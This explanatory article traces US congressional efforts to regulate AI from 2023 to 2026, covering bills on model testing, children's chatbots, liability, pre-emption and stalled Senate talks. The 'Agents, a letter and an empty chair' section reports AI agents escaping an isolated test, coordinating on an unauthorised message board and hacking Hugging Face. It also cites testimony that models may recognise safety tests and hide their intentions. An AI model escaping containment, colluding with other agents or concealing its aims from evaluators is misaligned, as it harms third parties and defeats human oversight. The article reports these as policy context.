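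The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. It was still there without a vote in June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The bill may also advance through a long draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which includes a title with the same main section headings as S. 2938 and another for the GUARD Act.

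### Romney's rival plan

In April 2024, before Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had been drafted as legislation, Mitt Romney published a separate framework for regulating the most powerful models with Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas and independent Angus King of Maine. It dealt only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

Their plan covered general-purpose models and models intended for one of the dangerous fields, if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would need a licence before releasing a model, and the regulator would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against the four risks. Licences would come in tiers, so a developer could publish a low-risk model openly but might be allowed to offer a more dangerous one only to customers it had vetted.

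This proposal was much better than Blumenthal and Hawley's framework at setting out when to refuse a licence and what to do about open-weight models. It did so by leaving out most of what their framework covered, including lawsuits, children, discrimination and deepfakes. A regulator would still have had to judge how much protection was enough, but only for four kinds of harm.

Romney's group had left the choice of regulator open, with options including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a body to coordinate existing agencies and a new agency. On 19 December 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made a new office in the Commerce Department the regulator. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney left the Senate.

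Blumenthal and Hawley used the same compute threshold in their bill the following September and chose the Energy Department. They left out the licence, which they had originally proposed.

### Personal data and copyrighted works

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the first of their 2025 bills, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, on 21 July. Axios (2025) reported that members of Congress were looking at data and copyright while regulating AI itself seemed "a distant goal". Hawley had just held a hearing on how companies obtained their training data, which he called "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", as Townhall reported.

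The bill would let people sue anyone who used or sold their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent. A company asking for consent would have to name every third party that would get access to the data. In the announcement from Hawley's office, Blumenthal said that consumers needed legal tools and should not be "relying on government enforcement alone". Hawley had made a similar argument in 2023.

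The bill's protection for personal data comes fairly directly from the framework, which had called for consumers to control how AI systems used their data. The protection for copyrighted works is new. The bill also creates a legal claim, whereas the Section 230 bill of June 2023 removed a defence. A novelist or a patient would still have to find out that a company had used their work or records. The framework's duty to disclose information about training data might have helped, but none of the 2025 bills would make developers give that information to the public.

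The Senate referred the data bill to the Judiciary Committee, where both sponsors sat. It had gone no further by June 2026, according to the wtfvote.us page *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal had more success with a bill about children. The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, followed several cases in which minors killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Hawley announced it on 28 October 2025 with Blumenthal, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democratic senator. Roll Call (2025) reported that the bill would require companies to verify users' ages.

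The version that passed committee has three main parts, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. It would bar companies from offering minors AI "companions" that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships. Chatbots would have to tell every user that they are not human and not a qualified professional. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with a minor or urged one towards self-harm or violence.

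The GUARD Act makes the framework's "strict limits" for children and its right to know when one is dealing with AI more concrete, at least for chatbots. The bill's age verification would affect adults too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. That is in tension with the senators' other bill, which aims to reduce how much personal data AI companies use.

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, shows that the bill had 11 cosponsors by December 2025. They ranged from Tom Cotton, a conservative from Arkansas, to Peter Welch. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) approved the bill by 22 votes to 0, after adopting a package of changes from Hawley without a recorded vote. It sent the bill to the full Senate as a substitute, a new text that replaces the original. Cruz, who had blocked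 the Section 230 bill in 2023, voted for this one.

PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported on 4 May that nobody had scheduled a floor vote on the GUARD Act. A week later, the bill joined the Senate's calendar of measures ready for consideration, according to wtfvote.us's *GUARD Act*. It was still there in June.

### AI as a product

Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act) with Richard Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when a system caused harm. The announcement from Hawley's office compares this to the way parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child.

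Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and plaintiffs such as the mother in the Character.AI case had already accused chatbot companies of defective design. The AI LEAD Act would settle the disagreement in these plaintiffs' favour by classifying AI systems as products.

*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, argues that the threat of lawsuits would encourage companies to design safer systems instead of rushing them to market. Hawley had argued for letting people sue before, but this bill relies less on a regulator than the framework did. It does not appear to have had a committee vote.

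### Agents, a letter and an empty chair

S. 2938 had been pending for almost a year when a series of hacks gave its sponsors a new argument. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a later investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

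In mid-September Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quoted their claim that recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. They also wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The House was about to leave until after the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated that it would not act on AI before then.

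The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument for more outside scrutiny, but S. 2938 might not have prevented it. The bill's ban applies only when a developer gives people access to a system outside its custody, and OpenAI was still testing these models. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to take part in the programme, so government testers might have seen the danger earlier. But the bill sets no rules for how securely a company must isolate a model during its own tests.

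On 30 September, Hawley held a hearing on the attacks as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). At the hearing, Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill.

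Hawley was more interested in liability. He called AI agents "a product" and said that people who made one recklessly should be responsible if it shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he was not sure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply worried about the attacks already happening. He also objected to AI companies asking for an antitrust exemption and, as he saw it, wanting to write their own regulations.

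Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, said in evidence that models were getting better at recognising safety tests and could come to hide their intentions during them. If so, a government test under S. 2938 could make a dangerous model look safe. He recommended "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers work inside a company throughout development, with the same access as its employees. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand a great deal of material, but it does not provide for anything like this.

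Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that hacking by agents is hard to punish because criminal laws often require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them with human offenders in mind. When hundreds of agents attack a website that nobody told them to attack, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person who intended it. Ohm thought existing consumer protection and injury law could address part of the problem. He also wanted AI developers to be strictly liable, at least when someone was killed or seriously hurt, and victims of agents' cyberattacks to have a right to sue.

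### Did Hawley introduce the bill on agents?

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Murphy unveiled the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), people who operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

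Hawley had presented the plan as a penalty for reckless design, but the test for developers looks easier to meet than recklessness. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, whereas a developer who "should have known" may only have been careless. In a civil case, this resembles the reasonable care standard that IBM had favoured in 2023 and is less demanding than Ohm's strict liability, but sending someone to prison for carelessness would be much more controversial.

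Accounts differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it, and Hawley's news release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". None of the three gives a bill number, which the Senate assigns on introduction. Hawley and Murphy had probably published a proposal by 1 October without yet introducing it.

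### What the bills keep from the framework

These bills cover only part of the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. They take up its proposals on children, personal data and lawsuits, but leave out the licensing requirement, the independent regulator and most of the transparency rules.

| Part of the 2023 framework | Later bill that carries it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced models | None | S. 2938 requires participation in testing and a plan that covers licensing |
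| Registration for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition | None | S. 2938 covers systems by compute, whatever their use |
| Independent oversight body | None | S. 2938 gives testing to the Energy Department |
| Testing before release | S. 2938 | Developers must participate, but a model need not pass |
| Incident reporting and a public database | None | S. 2938 defines incidents without requiring reports |
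| Conflict of interest rules for regulators | None | |
| Reports on AI's economic effects | S. 2938 | The yearly plan covers competition and labour markets |
| Right to sue for harm | Data bill, AI LEAD Act | Misuse of data and creative works, and harm from AI as a product |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | AI Agent Accountability Act, as announced | Hacking by agents |
| No Section 230 protection for AI | The June 2023 bill | Lapsed in January 2025 |
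| Export controls | None of these | Hawley introduced a separate bill on China in January 2025 |
| Information for users and researchers about models | None | S. 2938 gives information only to the government |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | GUARD Act | Chatbots only |
| Watermarks for deepfakes | None of these | |
| Control over personal data | Data bill | Consent before use, with a right to sue |
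| Strict limits on AI for children | GUARD Act | Bans companions and punishes sexual or self-harm content |
| Notice and human review of important decisions | None | |

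## Why has none of these proposals been enacted?

Congress came closest to enacting the ideas of 2023 in September 2026, when Republican and Democratic senators discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe AI models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. The senators had not agreed on a text, the House had almost no working days left before the election, and President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. The negotiators also had to settle whether a federal law should override state AI laws, a question the 2023 framework had left open.

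### Why pre-emption became the price

When IBM asked for pre-emption in June 2023, no state had a law on frontier models for Congress to override. By 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had one. This gave the companies more reason to want a single national standard, and supporters of regulation now had state laws that pre-emption could override.

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws without putting anything in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz's Senate version used federal broadband money to pressure states. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians exposed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting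 the only vote to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once he had lost. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, put some states' broadband funding at risk, and directed officials to draft a national framework for Congress to pass. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and lawsuits take years, so companies that wanted certainty still needed a statute.

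That made a bargain possible. Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to override state laws, and Democrats needed Republican votes and Trump's signature for binding safety rules. Cruz said that a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was too weak. To make a deal, they would first have had to agree on how strong the standard should be.

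### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed offer. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they called many of the states' efforts "serious work" but argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

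According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them, for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and let an outside organisation check twice a year that they were following the rules. Violations could have cost $1 million a day.

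Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have required the auditors of AI companies to get a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted the government to license the companies developing advanced AI. Representative Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, compared with an existing budget of $15 million. The centre's powers would have expired after three years, when its staff might only just have learned to use them well.

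Safety groups and industry both objected to the House draft bill. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The trade group NetChoice generally supported the effort but feared that what it called an "aggressive auditing regime" could expose companies' trade secrets. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

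Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. In July they introduced those parts as the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. The bill kept the published frameworks and outside audits, and would require developers to report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors also narrowed the pre-emption to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates. States would keep authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Representative Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the bill.

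ARI was only partly satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

Whether the exchange was good depends on the state. California had dropped compulsory outside audits from SB 53, so on that point the federal bill would be stricter than the law it replaced. Carson's objection is stronger for future dangers, because a state could not respond to a new one until Congress did or the pre-emption ended. Roll Call reported in September that the pre-emption would end after three years.

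House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one whose audit and reporting rules match those of the FRONTIER Act. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A power to block unsafe models

The Senate negotiators were considering something closer to a licence. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The report followed the Hugging Face attack and a series of public warnings from departing AI researchers. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on the bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

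*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report published the next day, described the bill under discussion, which would cover only the most advanced models. Their developers would owe a "duty of care", meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. Negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government would have.

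A blocking power, unlike a licence, would not delay a model while officials decided whether to approve it. But the regulator would have to discover the danger in time, which is hard without compulsory testing. The plan still went further than S. 2938, Blumenthal and Hawley's testing bill, which gives the government no power to reject a model because of its test results.

The duty of care resembled the reasonable care standard IBM supported in 2023, but with a different enforcer. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Neither Reuters report mentions a right for victims to sue, which remained mainly in Hawley's own bills.

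The negotiators wanted different things from the testing rules. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Cantwell wanted compulsory tests by scientists at the national laboratories, including tests for cyberattacks. She had commented on the bill but was not in the negotiations, which was awkward because she sat on the committee that would have to approve it.

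Republican leaders were not pushing hard for the bill either. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he thought it was the "right approach" but would have to see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Several senators said AI regulation was not discussed in any depth at their party's policy lunch that day. Republican leaders could also plausibly blame a lack of time, because the House planned to sit for only one week before the election on 3 November and the Senate for three.

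In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), a Semafor report published on 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that they did not yet have bipartisan agreement. The most likely sticking points are the blocking power and the scope of pre-emption, since each mattered a great deal to one side and required a concession from the other.

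### One day in September

Later on 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI safety board with access to models before their release. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz had blocked Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill the same way almost three years earlier.

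Warner almost certainly did not expect to succeed. Unanimous consent requires that no senator object, and a new board with early access to the industry's most valuable products was bound to draw an objection. The request did force an opponent to object in public. Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy had planned to use the same procedure for a much narrower proposal, an AI "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He told Semafor that anything broader "would be impossible" before the election and probably after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

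Also on 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name reflects an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

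The accord takes its audits from Congress's proposals but omits the penalties. No official can block a model under it, and a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment but no fine. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The accord has firmer dates than the White House commitments of July 2023, but it is no easier to enforce.

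The accord can't have been the immediate cause of the Senate bill's failure, because Semafor published Cruz and Klobuchar's remarks early that morning. But two weeks earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Republican senators therefore knew that the president was pursuing something else, and few of them would have been eager to vote for a bill he might veto.

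### The case against federal rules

Johnson thought that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. This is a serious argument against the pause that Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was demanding, but a weaker one against the Senate plan, which would have held back only models the government judged unsafe. It still partly applies to that plan, because a company might delay a release if it expected officials to object, and a court case could take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

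Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the China argument by saying he wanted to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" while slowing China down through chip controls and better security at American laboratories, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This depends on the chip controls working. If chips still reach China, American companies give up part of their lead to follow a safety rule that their competitors don't.

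Trump called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was right that laws against fraud and hacking apply to AI companies, but those laws gave no agency a general power to require tests before release. Under his approach, people would also have to trust whoever is president, which an independent oversight body was supposed to avoid.

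Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to act before Congress. He suggested "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves and Congress "could codify some" of the results. The comparison is odd because the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. The idea itself is more reasonable because companies know the most about testing their own models. The lack of agreed standards had also been a real obstacle to licensing in 2023, but Congress had since given the industry three years to develop them.

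Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, blamed Congress's inaction on technology executives, who he said wrote the laws meant to regulate them and funded politicians' campaigns. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it". Money probably made members more cautious, but it doesn't explain why the bills differed so much or why safety groups opposed some of them.

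Supporters of regulation had also failed to agree on a regulator. Blumenthal and Hawley chose the Energy Department, Obernolte and Trahan the Commerce Department, and Warner a new board. Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had proposed a commission to study the question, now had a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. Trahan said she wanted the work at Commerce, "out in the open", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". That criticism could fairly apply to an Energy Department programme with classified tests, although Commerce has fewer nuclear weapons experts.

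These sponsors disagreed with one another much less than they disagreed with Trump, but their differences still mattered. A senator who wanted to vote for AI safety had half a dozen bills to choose from and could sincerely prefer one that was not advancing. Hawley himself was asking for less by September, when he said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

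### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and AI immediately became an issue in their contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the candidates, Chuck Schumer and Maryland's Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" to support outside evaluation of models and hold AI companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without human direction.

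Van Hollen's plan included two of the three main ideas from 2023. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create. Instead of a new regulator, he proposed a joint House and Senate committee to oversee AI.

Hickenlooper preferred a select committee within the Senate. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint committee like the one Congress created in 1946 for atomic energy. That committee was unusually powerful because it could send bills to the floor itself. Hickenlooper's would "complement the work" of existing committees, so a bill would presumably still have to go through Commerce or Judiciary. A committee with its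 own expert staff could help senators write better legislation, but a lack of expertise was not what stopped them in September.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, also criticised Schumer's earlier attempt to educate senators, calling it a "consequential mistake" to have done so much of the work in private in 2023. They cited an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. A Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek found 91% support for AI safety guardrails, but "guardrails" could mean either a voluntary audit or a federal licence, so the companies and Blumenthal could both cite the result in support of their positions.

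Cantwell, who may now return as chair of the Commerce Committee, had published her own plan on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously. The plan falls somewhere between two of her earlier efforts, a planned bill to license the release of advanced models and a bill she cosponsored earlier in 2026 for voluntary testing standards. It was a six-point framework without legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that the penalties would "come out during discussions as we turn this into a bill". Blumenthal had said much the same about his own framework in 2023.

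Cruz said in September that any committee vote would have to happen in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. No agreed bill seems to have appeared by early December, when Newsweek was already writing about the next Congress. Every bill still pending, including the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, will lapse on 3 January 2027. In the House, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, were forming an AI safety caucus to build support.

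Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican votes if every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and to get his signature, Democrats would have to offer him something he wants, most obviously pre-emption.
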